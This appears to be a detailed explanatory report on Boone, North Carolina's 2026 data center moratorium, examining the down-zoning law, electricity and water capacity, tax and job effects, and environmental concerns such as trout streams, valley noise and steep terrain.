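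Setbacks are risky because they limit how much of a lot the owner can build on, and Lovelady thought increasing them could count as lowering density. In a town as small as Boone, a large setback could also amount to a ban. Under Haywood County's 750-foot setback, a lot would need more than 40 acres to have even one point far enough from every edge, and more to fit a building. If no M-1 lot was large enough, Boone would struggle to persuade a judge that such a rule still permitted data centers. Buncombe's 100-foot distance from homes would be much easier to defend.

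Boone could also keep data centers in M-1 but require a special use permit for each project. Lovelady was unsure whether adding that requirement to a permitted use is a down-zoning.

Under the rule on nonconformities, a town is better off acting early. New standards for vacant land might not create a nonconformity, Lovelady wrote, because nothing there can fall out of compliance. Michael Poston, Jackson County's planning director, gave the same reason for a moratorium, telling Perri that problems with nonconformities and down-zoning begin once a county has a data center. Being proactive, as George wanted, therefore had a legal advantage that isn't mentioned in the minutes. Boone still has to define its terms carefully. If "data processing facility" covered an existing business's server room and the new standards didn't fit it, the town could accidentally create a nonconformity.

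Boone could point out that the law refers to permitted uses "specified" in an ordinance, and that the UDO specifies manufacturing, not data centers. Lovelady also noted that "fewer uses" could mean a simple count, in which case a town that removed one use and added two would arguably not have down-zoned. Both arguments are risky, because a judge who favors the free use of land could reject them.

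Joyce, Lovelady and Morris (2026) point out in *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* that the down-zoning law applies to zoning, so an amendment to a separate subdivision ordinance could not be a down-zoning. By the same reasoning, a general noise ordinance for every business in Boone should be safer than a UDO noise limit for data centers alone.

George's stated goal goes further than Meade's advice. In March the mayor said the moratorium would give Boone time to develop regulations and prohibitions to keep data centers out, WataugaOnline reported. The town can probably write an explicit ban for districts where its code doesn't allow data centers now, because no owner there would lose a permitted use. A ban in M-1 would need every owner's consent. If Boone adopted very strict M-1 standards, a developer could quote the mayor to argue that they were a ban in disguise.

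### The Chatham County lawsuit

Eco TIP West's lawyers used a similar tactic in April 2026, when they sued over Chatham County's twelve-month moratorium. They quoted the county board's chair on guiding "where and how" data centers could operate. The company wants to build a 750 MW data center, with crypto mining, in an industrial park of more than 400 acres. It says it spent over $11 million on the project before the county adopted the moratorium on February 11.

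The company's broadest argument, which would threaten moratoria across the state, is that a county may not pause applications while it prepares a down-zoning, because the law forbids a local government to "initiate" one. The company also says that counties have no authority to regulate water or electricity, and that a year is too long when a county can amend its zoning text in 90 days or less. If courts accepted the first argument, Boone's best defense would be Meade's February advice, which ruled out removing data centers from M-1 and described the moratorium as time to write standards.

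A state judge later exempted the company from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. An owner in Boone would have trouble getting the same exemption, because state law protects projects on which a developer has already spent substantial money in reliance on a valid approval, and no one was known to have even applied in Boone. The ruling also did not end the uncertainty about down-zoning. The program for the UNC School of Government's workshop on September 10, 2026, still included the question of how far new data center rules could legally go.

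### Attempts to change the law

Legislators began trying to undo the down-zoning law almost immediately. In 2025 they introduced statewide repeal bills and at least a dozen local ones, including one for Buncombe County. Joyce and colleagues report only one success, an exemption that allowed Mills River, a mountain town in Henderson County, to adopt its new development ordinance. More local bills followed in 2026. LegiList's *Restore Down-Zoning Auth./Woodfin* (2026) describes one for Woodfin, a town next to Asheville that has also paused data centers. That bill went to a Senate committee in April.

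Meanwhile, the legislature further reduced local control. Since October 2025, Boone's development rules have not applied to building projects that the University of North Carolina system or one of its campuses manages or authorizes in Watauga County. If Appalachian State wanted to build a data center in Boone, neither the moratorium nor the town's permanent standards would likely stop it.

The state budget law of July 2026 increased the legal risk to towns that adopt flawed zoning ordinances. The North Carolina Bar Association's *North Carolina's 2026 Budget Bill Makes Sweeping Changes to Land Use and Zoning Law* (2026) reports that opponents now have three years instead of one to challenge an ordinance's text, and that developers' trade groups can sue on behalf of their members. If a court finds a town liable in one of these suits, it must order the town to pay the winner's legal fees. Standards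 that Boone adopts in early 2027 could therefore be challenged as late as 2030.

Legal risk can be enough to stop a local government from adopting a moratorium. Laissle (2026) reported in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* that Forsyth County's proposed moratorium failed in the fall of 2026 after the county attorney warned of possible lawsuits.

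## Electricity, jobs and taxes: what a data center would cost and bring Boone

How much legal risk Boone should accept depends partly on how much harm a data center would do and what the town would give up by refusing one. After the March vote, Mayor Dalton George told The Appalachian, the university's student newspaper, that Boone has "a small utility" and that the strain of a data center "cannot be overstated." George also said that "the economic benefit of data centers is overstated."

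The mayor did not say which utility the remark was about. It came just after a mention of energy costs, which suggests electricity, but it could also have been about water, because the town owns its water system and Appalachian State University owns the electric utility. Both utilities are small. The claim is easier to test for electricity because the electric utility has to give its figures to state regulators.

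### Boone's electric utility

New River Light and Power (NRLP), a nonprofit run by the university's finance division, supplies Boone and some of the land around it. A state statute and an agreement with Blue Ridge Energy, a member-owned cooperative, separate the two utilities' territories, according to NRLP's *About* page. In May 2026 a consultant for NRLP told the North Carolina Utilities Commission that the utility had just over 9,000 customers and a peak demand just under 50 MW, and that it bought about 225,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, as transcribed in FindTube's *Technical Conference* (2026).

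NRLP owns no power plants or transmission lines. Since January 2022 it has bought its power from Carolina Power Partners under a 20-year contract, and it pays other utilities to carry the power to Boone. The contract has two main charges. The capacity charge is a set price for each kilowatt of NRLP's demand at the monthly peak. The energy charge covers the supplier's fuel and a small amount for running its plant. NRLP passes its wholesale costs on to customers without adding a profit.

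Those costs jumped just as the council took up data centers. On February 23, 2026, two days before George asked for a moratorium, the North Carolina Utilities Commission announced that NRLP's customers would pay about $7.57 million more a year for wholesale power. The increase a year earlier was $734,647, according to the commission's *Notice to the Public* (2025). The commission's *Notice to the Public* (2026) says the bill for a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would rise from $111.16 to $145.95, or 31.3%. Large commercial customers would face an average increase of 39.3%. NRLP had already applied in December 2022 for a general rate increase of about 14%, partly to pay for a new substation, according to the commission's *New River Light and Power Company* page.

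In a letter to customers, NRLP's general manager, Makdad (2026), attributed the 2026 increase to growing demand and extreme weather. No data center in Boone was involved, but data centers elsewhere may have contributed. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Annual Report Regarding Long Range Needs for Expansion of Electric Generation Facilities* (2025) reports that demand across the Carolinas is growing much faster than planners had expected, partly because of data centers. Boone's customers buy power in that wider market, so a moratorium in Boone cannot protect them from growing demand elsewhere.

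### A 5 MW center and a 50 MW center

The county staff's ratio of 700 homes per megawatt implies that each home uses about 12,500 kilowatt-hours a year. Homes in Boone use less, perhaps because so many students live in small apartments. New River Light and Power (2021) told customers that its average household used about 750 kilowatt-hours a month, or 9,000 a year. At that rate, one megawatt would supply about 970 Boone homes.

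The table compares two possible data centers with NRLP's existing system. It assumes each data center runs at full load all year, which makes the yearly figures somewhat high.

| | 5 MW center | 50 MW center |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent homes, by the county's ratio | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| Equivalent homes, by NRLP's 2021 average | about 4,900 | about 49,000 |
| Electricity used per year | 43,800 MWh | 438,000 MWh |
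| Compared with NRLP's yearly purchases | 19% | 195% |
| Increase in NRLP's peak demand | about 10% | about 100% |

George's claim about strain fits the 50 MW center much better than the 5 MW one. A 50 MW center would double NRLP's peak demand and nearly triple the electricity the utility has to buy. NRLP would need much more power from its supplier, or a second supplier, and probably new transmission capacity and at least one substation. A 5 MW center would be a very large customer for NRLP, but it would raise the peak by a tenth, which is a more ordinary increase to plan for.

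MountainTrue warned Boone residents that a single data center can require hundreds of megawatts, which is true of the largest ones. A 200 MW center would need four times as much power as NRLP delivers at its peak, so its developer would effectively have to bring in a new electric system.

NRLP's prices may also deter developers. Since March 2026, its large commercial customers have paid about 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for wholesale power. At that price, a 5 MW center would pay about $3.7 million a year and a 50 MW center about $37 million, before NRLP's other charges. A cryptocurrency miner could find lower prices elsewhere. The developer of a large data center might try to negotiate its own terms.

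### When other customers pay

A utility that builds a line or substation for a new customer usually recovers the cost through bills over many years. If that customer closes early or uses less power than it promised, the remaining customers may have to cover the rest, unless the new customer paid for the construction up front. NRLP has so few customers to share such a loss that an unrecovered $10 million would cost them about $1,100 each.

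Other customers can also pay more for the power itself. Suppose NRLP had to buy the electricity for a 50 MW center at 2 cents per kilowatt-hour more than it pays now. The center would use about two-thirds of all the electricity NRLP bought. If NRLP averaged the extra cost across all customers, each kilowatt-hour would cost about 1.3 cents more, and a home using 750 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more. A separate rate for the data center, based on the cost of the power it uses, would prevent this.

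A steady customer can also lower other customers' bills. NRLP's average demand is about 26 MW, just over half its peak, so it pays for capacity it needs only a few hours a month. A data center uses power day and night, so the 5 MW center would increase NRLP's electricity sales by 19% but its peak by only 10%, which would reduce the capacity cost in each kilowatt-hour by several percent. This works only if Carolina Power Partners sells the extra capacity at the contract price.

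A cryptocurrency mine could help even more by shutting down at peak times, but its contract would have to require it. According to its neighbors, the mine outside Murphy kept running during the Christmas 2022 blackouts.

New River Light and Power (NRLP) already has rules that give its other customers some protection. Its *Electric Service Regulations* classify a substation that serves only one customer as "extra facilities." The customer must sign a contract to pay for it before NRLP installs it, and NRLP may refuse if the project isn't feasible or could harm service to others.

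The rules are weaker for other upgrades. NRLP will extend its system if the customer pays, or if it expects the added revenue over 60 months to cover the cost. The rule refers to revenue before NRLP pays for power. A 5 MW center would pay more than $18 million in wholesale charges over five years, which could justify a very expensive upgrade under this rule even though that money would go to the supplier. NRLP also caps deposits at two months' estimated bills. The wholesale part of that center's deposit would be about $620,000, which would cover little of the loss if the center closed early.

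Utilities elsewhere have written special rates for very large customers, called large-load tariffs. CoBank, a lender to rural utilities, describes a national database that lists 53 such tariffs proposed or approved for 2025. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) recommends them as one way to stop costs from shifting to other customers, along with construction payments and exit fees for customers that leave. A bill in the North Carolina General Assembly shows how the terms fit together:

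- The customer signs up for at least 20 years, so the utility has time to recover its investment.
- The customer pays for a minimum share of the power it reserved, even if it doesn't use it.
- The customer pays construction costs before service begins.

A House proposal for a different bill, Senate Bill 730, would require contracts of at least 15 years, but only for data centers using 100 MW or more, a threshold twice NRLP's peak demand. Boone would therefore have to rely on NRLP's terms. The utility applied in March 2026 to amend its service rules. The North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Order Requiring Final Approval of Amended Service Regulations* (2026) describes the purpose as helping customers understand the terms and avoiding disputes, and does not mention data centers.

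The town council controls neither utility's rates. The commission must approve NRLP's rates, and Blue Ridge Energy's board sets its own. Boone can use zoning to limit a data center's size or, in some districts, to keep it out, but protection against higher bills has to come from the utility's contract with the data center.

### Boone's climate goals

For the March hearing, Boone's planners gave the council excerpts from two town plans (Town of Boone, *Staff Report*, 2026). Under the Community Climate Action Plan, Boone aims to become a leader in clean, local, renewable energy and to make its buildings highly efficient. Energy used in homes and commercial buildings accounts for 38% of the community's greenhouse gas emissions. Under the comprehensive plan, Boone Next, the town will be climate-neutral and new projects should minimize energy use. The town should consider these principles carefully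 in every development decision, but the plan sets no limit on a building's electricity use.

Even a small data center would make those goals harder to reach. A 5 MW center would increase the electricity NRLP buys by almost a fifth. If efficient gas plants supplied the power, emitting roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the center would add about 17,500 tons a year, as much as 3,800 typical cars emit. The center would use about 280,000 kilowatt-hours every 56 hours, as much as the 28 small solar systems connected to NRLP's lines sent the utility in all of 2025.

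A data center could buy renewable power from NRLP, which sells customers blocks of 250 kilowatt-hours for an extra $7.24 each. Covering all of the 5 MW center's use would add about $1.27 million a year, or about a third of its wholesale power bill, if NRLP could find that much renewable electricity. A company with its own climate target might pay that, but a cryptocurrency miner probably would not.

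A data center would conflict with the town's plans, which measure emissions within Boone. Refusing one helps Boone meet its own target but does less for the climate. If the developer builds in another town on the same regional grid, total emissions will be about the same. Boone's cool air might even reduce the electricity needed for cooling.

### Google in Lenoir

The best local evidence on jobs and taxes comes from Lenoir, in neighboring Caldwell County, where Google announced a data center in 2007. Good Jobs First's *Subsidy Tracker Individual Entry* lists a planned investment of $600 million, 210 jobs and a subsidy package worth $254.7 million, or about $1.2 million for each promised job. In 2013, Google announced another $600 million investment, according to Area Development's *Google Invests An Additional $600 Million In Lenior, North Carolina, Data Center* (2013).

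Google delivered more jobs than it had promised. Google's *Up through the night* says the company created more than 250, and Business North Carolina's *Google mulls $600M Lenoir expansion, aided by tax breaks* puts employment at 400. Inside Climate News' *What Is the Economic Impact of Data Centers?* reports that a 2024 agreement with the county and city lets Google treat its number of employees as a trade secret and keep its energy and water use confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many jobs the site provides per megawatt, which Boone would need to estimate employment at a smaller center.

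Google paid about $5.2 million in property taxes in 2025, nearly 10% of what Caldwell County collected. That is about half of what Boone expects to raise in property tax townwide. The taxes and jobs in Lenoir are direct benefits to the community, though Andy Hill of MountainTrue told Boone's council that data centers bring no direct local benefit.

In October 2024, Caldwell County and the City of Lenoir agreed to give back part of the tax on Google's planned expansion for 20 years. Google would get back 50% of the tax on new real property, such as land and buildings, and 85% of the tax on personal property, which includes the computers. According to GoFoothills' *Caldwell County and City of Lenoir approve economic development incentive for Google* (2024), the county can take back the grants if Google doesn't meet its commitments, and Google would contribute $6.8 million toward the water supply.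 Business North Carolina described the expansion as a possible $600 million investment with up to 30 new jobs. Google later announced a $1 billion investment, according to Caldwell EDC, the county's economic development office.

The state ranks Caldwell County, which includes Lenoir, among its most economically distressed, so local officials there have a stronger reason than Boone's to trade tax revenue for investment. Boone has a large university and steady tourism but little land to build on. The Lenoir expansion alone would cover about 60 acres.

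### Evidence from Georgia and Oregon

Research in Georgia supports George's point about permanent jobs. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025) reports a University of Georgia estimate that the state's sales-tax break for data centers had produced 8,505 jobs from construction and 1,641 from operations. Construction work can be valuable, but in Boone it would end when the building opened, and many of the workers would probably come from outside the county.

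The estimate counts only activity that the researchers thought would not have come to Georgia without the tax break. That activity brought in an estimated $41.5 million in state tax revenue in fiscal year 2025, while Georgia gives up hundreds of millions of dollars a year in potential sales tax, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). The university also had to lower its original projections of jobs and economic impact. The audit summary still found that the growth in Georgia's economy well exceeded the lost revenue. Both findings can be true because a state collects only a small part of economic growth as tax.

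Local governments can do better than states at raising revenue from data centers. Google's newest data center in The Dalles, Oregon, brought in about $9.8 million in taxes and fees in 2025, its first year of operation, nearly double the early projections (Peterson, 2026, *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*). City and county officials had negotiated the terms in 2021, so the revenue reflects their bargaining as much as the data center itself.

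### North Carolina's sales-tax exemption

North Carolina has subsidized data centers since 2010 by exempting them from sales tax. To qualify, a project must attract at least $75 million in private investment within five years, meet the county's wage standard and offer health insurance to full-time employees. Inside Climate News reported in April 2026 that the exemptions cost state and local governments as much as $57 million a year. The state Commerce Department said it could not calculate the benefits because companies don't have to report the necessary information.

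In June 2026, Governor Josh Stein proposed that North Carolina accept no new applications for its data center tax incentives after 2026 and end the incentives completely by 2033 (Wagner, 2026, *Gov. Stein proposes phasing out North Carolina's tax incentives for data centers*). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, replied that this would signal the state was "closed for business" (Skibell, 2026, *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan*).

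Carolina Journal's *NC budget scales back data center tax break* (2026) reported that the budget the legislature passed that summer repealed the exemption for electricity but left other tax breaks in place. The remaining breaks cover items such as computers, cooling equipment and construction materials, according to WFAE's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026). The electricity exemption had saved a 100 MW data center up to $2.2 million a year, so losing it would cost a 5 MW center up to about $110,000 a year.

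The remaining exemption, from sales tax, is worth far more. North Carolina charges 4.75% sales tax, and counties add at least 2%. A qualifying data center that buys $100 million of computers therefore avoids at least $6.75 million in sales tax. Boone's property tax on the same computers would be $440,000 in the first year, and less as they aged.

### What Boone might collect

A data center full of AI chips could still bring Boone a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Marble data center's 65 MW of computing equipment at $2.5 billion, or about $38 million per megawatt. At that cost, a 5 MW center would be worth about $190 million and owe the town about $850,000 in taxes in its first year. According to WataugaOnline, Boone's proposed 2026-27 budget raised the property tax rate by four cents, which brings in a little under $1 million, so one small AI data center could have replaced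 most of that increase.

A 50 MW center at the same cost per megawatt would owe about $8.5 million, compared with the $10.76 million the town expects from all its property taxes. These estimates are high because most of the value is in computers, which lose taxable value quickly unless the owner replaces them, and because a conventional data center has much cheaper equipment. The town could also give up most of the money through incentives. If Boone offered the terms Google got for its Lenoir expansion, and computers made up three-quarters of the value, the town would keep about $200,000 of the 5 MW center's $850,000.

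A 5 MW cryptocurrency mine would pay only about $13,000 a year in tax, at the rate Cherokee County collected from the 104 MW Marble site in its last full year as a mine. George's second claim is therefore right about mines. It is also right about permanent jobs at most data centers, but it is wrong about property tax from a data center full of AI chips, unless the town gives the tax back.

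## Water, noise and steep land: the concerns particular to a mountain town

If George's "small utility" was the town's water system, the strain would depend mostly on how a data center was cooled. A data center that evaporated water for cooling could be among Boone's largest water customers, while one with dry coolers, the outdoor radiators of some closed-loop systems, might need no more water than an office.

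### Where Boone gets its water

Boone is near the top of its river basin, so its streams are small. For decades the town relied on two intakes from the 1980s, one on the South Fork of the New River and one on Winkler Creek. According to the NC Division of Water Quality's *New River Basin Plan* (2011), only 19.5 square miles drain to the South Fork intake and 5.7 to the Winkler Creek intake. The town must normally leave 4 cubic feet per second flowing in the South Fork and 2.4 in Winkler Creek.

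State regulators plan for drought with a figure called the 7Q10, the lowest seven-day flow likely to occur once in ten years. Near Brownwood, farther down the South Fork, engineers estimated it at 35.61 cubic feet per second (cfs), or about 0.35 cfs for each square mile of land upstream. At that rate, the land above Boone's two older intakes would supply about 8.8 cfs in a very dry week. After the required releases, the town would have about 1.8 million gallons a day, all of it from the South Fork. A federal permit lets Boone take up to 4.6 cfs (about 3 million gallons a day) from the two streams in any conditions, but that would be more than half of that drought flow. Fish and insects can survive flows that low for a short time but do badly if the low flow lasts or recurs.

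Boone eased this problem with a third intake, at Brownwood, which can draw 4 million gallons a day. Ham's *Town of Boone Honors Current and Former Employees* reports that the town evaluated 27 possible sources and that the project cost just over $42 million, more than any earlier public project in Boone. The project also raised the treatment plant's capacity from 3 million to 4.5 million gallons a day. The water travels about 12 miles uphill to the plant, according to High Country Press' *New River Water Intake Project Awaiting Final USDA Inspection*.

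A fourth water source would be hard to find. The Watauga River is nearby, but using it would require more pumping and a state permit to move water between river basins, according to Wood's *Why the Town of Boone Didn’t Locate Proposed Intake Project*. *Basin 11 New River*, a summary by the NC Division of Water Resources, reports that wells in the area yield relatively little. It also gives Boone's average use as about 1.5 million gallons a day in 1997 and projects 2.2 million for 2010. If current use is near that projection, the plant has plenty of spare capacity on an average day.

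Spare capacity at the plant doesn't help much when the river is low. On July 1, 2026, Boone imposed mandatory limits on watering lawns, filling pools and washing cars, with fines of up to $500. The Appalachian's *Town of Boone enacts water restrictions amid drought* described the statewide drought as the worst since 2007. The university, which has its own reservoir, set no mandatory limits. The town lifted its limits on August 12 but still asked customers to keep showers to four minutes and run water-cooled air conditioning for fewer hours, according to WSOC-TV's *Boone eases water restrictions* (2026). Reece (2026) reported in *Drought Monitor Update* that the drought was worsening again across the state by mid-September.

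A data center can't easily run its cooling for fewer hours. A $500 fine would also mean little to a company running a 5 MW center, which would spend an estimated $3.7 million a year on wholesale power. Before a data center opened, Boone would need to settle what would happen in a drought.

### How much water a data center would use

Jason Walker, Watauga County's planning director, said large data centers use 1.5 million gallons of water a day, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*, which cites the Watauga Democrat. That is a third of what Boone's plant can treat in a day and about what the whole town used daily in 1997. Charlotte city staff expected one data center to use up to 1.2 million gallons a day in summer, as much as 4,000 homes use, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (2026).

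A data center that uses 1.5 million gallons of water a day is probably too big for Boone. If evaporation did all the cooling, that would be enough water for about 120 MW, more than twice the peak demand of Boone's electric utility. The table shows estimated water use for the two smaller data centers from the electricity cost comparison. The estimates assume that evaporation removes all the heat and that the operator flushes away a quarter of the water to remove minerals.

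| | 5 MW center | 50 MW center |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporated per day | 47,500 gallons | 475,000 gallons |
| Flushed away per day | about 16,000 gallons | about 158,000 gallons |
| Total water needed per day | about 63,000 gallons | about 633,000 gallons |
| Share of Boone's treatment capacity | 1.4% | 14% |
| Compared with the town's projected average use for 2010 | 3% | 29% |

Real data centers often use less. A federal energy laboratory in Golden, Colorado, has a data center that draws about one megawatt. By the laboratory's figures, the center used about 9,000 gallons a day per megawatt with cooling towers alone, and about half that after the laboratory added a dry cooler to do part of the cooling. At the lower rate, a 5 MW center would use about 22,000 gallons a day, about what 75 homes use by Charlotte's ratio.

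A data center's design can affect its water use more than its size does. A 300 MW center proposed in Apex, near Raleigh, would have used up to a million gallons a day, according to Haw River Assembly's *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption*. That is much less per megawatt than the Colorado data center used even with its dry cooler. The assembly, an environmental group, argues that regulators should not use floor area to predict water use, because a small, dense building can use more than a large, air-cooled one. Floor area determines which data centers Buncombe County's rules and Henderson County's proposed rules cover.

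JoCo Report's *Harnett County Imposes Moratorium On Data Centers* includes a more favorable view from a county meeting, that "looped water systems" have reduced water use. These systems can save water if they release heat through a dry cooler instead of an evaporative tower. Boone's climate suits dry coolers well. Many liquid-cooled AI systems can run on coolant at about 100°F, and Boone's air is cooler than that even on the hottest afternoons, so they can release heat to it all year.

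The town could therefore require dry cooling and still leave a developer with a workable project. Unlike Buncombe County, it also owns its water system, so it could put a daily limit on water use in the data center's service contract.

MountainTrue warns that data centers need "millions of gallons" of water and can deplete local water tables. This warning is hard to apply to a small data center on town water. It is more plausible outside town, where a developer might rely on wells, as Core Scientific does in Marble.

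### Warm water, coolants and trout

Andy Hill of MountainTrue warned the council about "superheated" water. Strictly, that term means liquid water above its boiling point, which data centers don't release. Water from a cooling tower is more likely to be between 70 and 95°F.

That is still too warm for trout. Brook trout, the species native to these mountains, do best in water below about 65°F, and temperatures in the mid-70s can kill them. Rainbow and brown trout tolerate only a few degrees more. *North Carolina Moratoria* reports that about 140 people attended a meeting on data centers in Swain County, also in the mountains, on March 31, 2026, and that their concerns included fisheries and mountain watersheds.

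The effect on a stream depends on how much warm water enters it and how much cold water dilutes it. If a 5 MW center released its 16,000 gallons a day at 90°F into a 65°F stream flowing at 4 cfs, the stream would warm by about 0.15°F. That flow is the minimum the town normally leaves below its older South Fork intake. A 50 MW center would warm the same stream by about 1.4°F, as would the 5 MW center if the stream had a tenth of the flow.

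A company needs a state permit under the federal Clean Water Act to discharge directly into a stream. In waters that North Carolina classifies for trout, heated discharges may not raise the water temperature by more than 0.9°F or push it above 68°F. In this example, the 50 MW center would exceed the 0.9°F limit, and so would the 5 MW center on the small creek. If a data center instead cooled its computers by running stream water through once and returning it, the heat from 5 MW of computers would warm a 4 cfs stream by about 19°F, which the state could not lawfully permit in trout water.

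A data center in Boone would more likely send its wastewater to the town's sewage plant, which already handles some industrial wastewater. The plant discharges to a part of the South Fork that the state does not classify as trout water, according to the NC Division of Water Resources' *Public Notice* (2026). Temperature limits are looser there, but the data center's warm water would mix with the rest of the town's sewage before reaching the river, so it would be unlikely to change the river noticeably.

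Hill's concern about chemicals is harder to dismiss. Cooling tower operators add biocides to stop bacteria and algae from growing, and corrosion inhibitors to protect the metal. Closed loops often contain propylene glycol, a fairly nontoxic antifreeze. If a large amount leaked into a creek, bacteria would feed on it and use up oxygen fish need. The sewage plant removes about 99% of common pollutants, WataugaOnline reported. Glycol breaks down readily in sewage treatment, but treatment only partly removes some corrosion inhibitors.

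The South Fork carries Boone's treated wastewater downstream past the town's newest water intake. Anything the sewage plant fails to remove could therefore end up in the river water that Boone treats for drinking. A data center could affect the breweries Hill mentioned in the same way, although those on town water would be using treated water. The town could reduce the risk by requiring a list of all coolants and additives, containment around tanks and outdoor equipment, and a disposal plan.

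### How noise carries in a valley

MountainTrue warned of a "24/7 drone of servers, fans, and diesel backup generators." The fans run day and night, but the generators normally don't.

On clear, still nights, cold air drains down the slopes and collects on the valley floor under a layer of warmer air. Sound travels faster in the warmer air, so the waves bend back toward the ground. Someone half a mile away may clearly hear equipment at 3 a.m. that was inaudible the previous afternoon. This could partly explain the wide range of noise readings in one yard outside Murphy.

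A sound wall works by blocking the direct path between the equipment and the listener, so the eight-foot wall that Henderson County requires around cryptocurrency mines does little for a hillside house 100 feet higher up. Sound crossing a valley also passes well above the ground, which would otherwise absorb some of it. British guidance on wind farm noise adds 3 decibels to the predicted level for this reason, which doubles the sound power, though most people would notice only a small difference.

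High-pitched noise fades faster with distance than low-pitched noise. Over a kilometer on a humid 50°F day, air absorbs about 33 decibels of a high whine at 4,000 hertz but less than half a decibel of a low hum at 125 hertz. A distant neighbor is more likely to hear the hum. Most noise ordinances use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low frequencies, so a data center could meet a 55-decibel limit and still bother people.

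A 5 MW center could need about five large chillers. If each produced 70 decibels at 33 feet, together they would produce about 77. As the sound spread, it would fall to about 47 decibels at 1,000 feet, or 50 with the valley adjustment. This is under Buncombe County's 55-decibel cap but easy to hear where the night level is below 40.

Boone's cool climate also helps limit noise. Halving a fan's speed cuts its noise by roughly 15 decibels, and a well-designed cooling system can slow its fans on cool nights, when sound carries farthest. Boone would have to write a nighttime noise limit strict enough to make developers pay for such equipment. Complying would be much harder for an open-air cryptocurrency mine, which at 5 MW would have well over a thousand machines.

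### Slopes, floodplains and Hurricane Helene

The council's comprehensive plan, Boone Next, calls for development that does less harm to steep slopes, streams, wetlands and flood hazard areas. It also prioritizes land inside the town limits for infill and redevelopment, according to the Town of Boone hearing packet. A data center in a vacant industrial building could satisfy both policies, while one on an undeveloped hillside would conflict with the first.

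Building on a slope means moving a lot of earth, and the amount grows much faster than the area being leveled. A 5 MW center might need a level area 300 feet on each side. On a 20% slope, the ground would rise 60 feet across that area, and the builder would have to dig about 25,000 cubic yards out of the upper half to fill the lower half. That is more than the 21,000 cubic yards the contractor blasted along about 11 miles of the town's new water pipeline, according to Garney's *USDA Raw Water Project Division 4*. A level area 1,000 feet on each side would be about 11 times as large but would require digging out roughly 930,000 cubic yards, or 37 times as much.

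Flat land in the mountains is often beside a stream, where it can flood. Builders can often use such land if they raise or floodproof the building, but a data center also has diesel tanks, batteries and coolant outside or on the ground floor. A flood that broke them open could carry the contents into the South Fork, upstream of the Brownwood intake.

Boone's residents experienced this kind of risk in September 2024, when Hurricane Helene flooded low ground in town and washed out roads across Watauga County. The storm also set off more than 2,000 landslides in the southern Appalachians. In Asheville, it wrecked the main pipes from the city's reservoirs, leaving residents without drinkable tap water for 53 days. The superintendent of Boone's sewage plant said it kept operating throughout.

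Alex Edgerton, the resident who cited Helene in February 2026, was right that local infrastructure was still recovering. WataugaOnline reported that the county commissioners' April agenda included a Helene recovery grant for recycling equipment and federal money for trail repairs. In May the town sought engineers to raise the electrical and mechanical equipment at its South Fork intake by one story, according to ConstructConnect (2026), a site that lists construction contracts. The listing doesn't mention Helene, but raising the equipment would help protect it from floods.

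Edgerton also feared that a data center could displace residents. A small one would bring few new workers to compete for housing, so it probably would not displace anyone unless the developer bought land with homes on it. The argument about infrastructure is stronger, because Boone would have had to plan new water and sewer connections for a data center while it was still making its existing system safer.

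### Whether the terrain would keep a large data center away

County staff had warned that Watauga's climate, land and fiber lines could attract developers. The cool climate reduces the electricity and water a data center needs for cooling. Google has long run a data center in Lenoir, less than 30 miles away, which shows that a large technology company can get the fiber connections it needs in this part of the state. The warning about land applies much more to the rest of the county than to Boone itself.

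Steep ground would probably not deter a developer with enough money. Digging out the larger site would cost about $28 million, assuming a price of $30 a cubic yard, which could be low for hard rock. A data center on a site that size could cost billions of dollars. At the same price per yard, the earthwork for the 5 MW center would cost about $750,000, while the data center itself would cost about $190 million if it were full of AI chips.

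A very large data center inside Boone was unlikely even without a moratorium. Enough land in one piece would be hard to find, and getting enough power from the town's small electric utility would be harder still. A developer could find flatter land near bigger power lines in many other parts of North Carolina. The county has more room than the town, but a developer there would still have to bring in the power.

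None of this would keep out a cryptocurrency mine or a data center of a few megawatts, because neither needs much land.

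## The March 23 vote and what the ordinance says

The Boone council took up the moratorium at a special meeting at 5 p.m. on Monday, March 23, 2026, with nothing else on the agenda. It had asked its staff to prepare a moratorium 26 days earlier. The town had advertised the hearing in the Watauga Democrat, a local newspaper, on March 11 and March 18.

A capacity crowd cheered the result, WHQR reported. Mayor Dalton George put the crowd at nearly 100 people in an Instagram post cited by The Appalachian. That number is plausible for a full council chamber, but it comes from a supporter of the moratorium.

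All five council members voted yes. None of the news reports mentions a speaker against the moratorium, probably because no developer had a project at stake. Eco TIP West reported that at Chatham County's hearing in February, four people spoke against a moratorium and twelve in favor. Three of the four opponents were one company's manager, attorney and engineer. Owners of manufacturing land in Boone stood to lose a possible buyer for a year, but the news reports don't mention any of them attending the hearing.

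George told WHQR afterward that the point of local government was to "just represent what most of your folks feel," and that this had happened that night. He may have been right about majority opinion, but 100 people is about one resident in 190, and MountainTrue had campaigned against data centers in Boone before the hearing.

### What the moratorium covers

The ordinance in the hearing packet is a draft about two pages long. Its number and signature lines are blank, it misspells the town's name once as "Bone," and it has two sections numbered 4. The news reports don't mention any amendment at the meeting, so the council probably adopted the draft with little or no change.

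For twelve months, the town "shall not accept or approve" an application to establish, construct or erect a cryptocurrency mining facility, a data processing facility, a data center or a "similar use." The moratorium affects only projects that need the town's approval, so a business can keep running its server room and a resident can keep mining cryptocurrency on a home computer.

The ordinance defines none of these terms. "Data processing facility" is especially vague, since a payroll company or a medical billing office also processes data. "Similar use" is vaguer still, and the planning staff would have to decide what counts as similar. North Carolina courts read unclear zoning rules in the landowner's favor, so the vagueness could help a developer argue that a project falls outside the moratorium.

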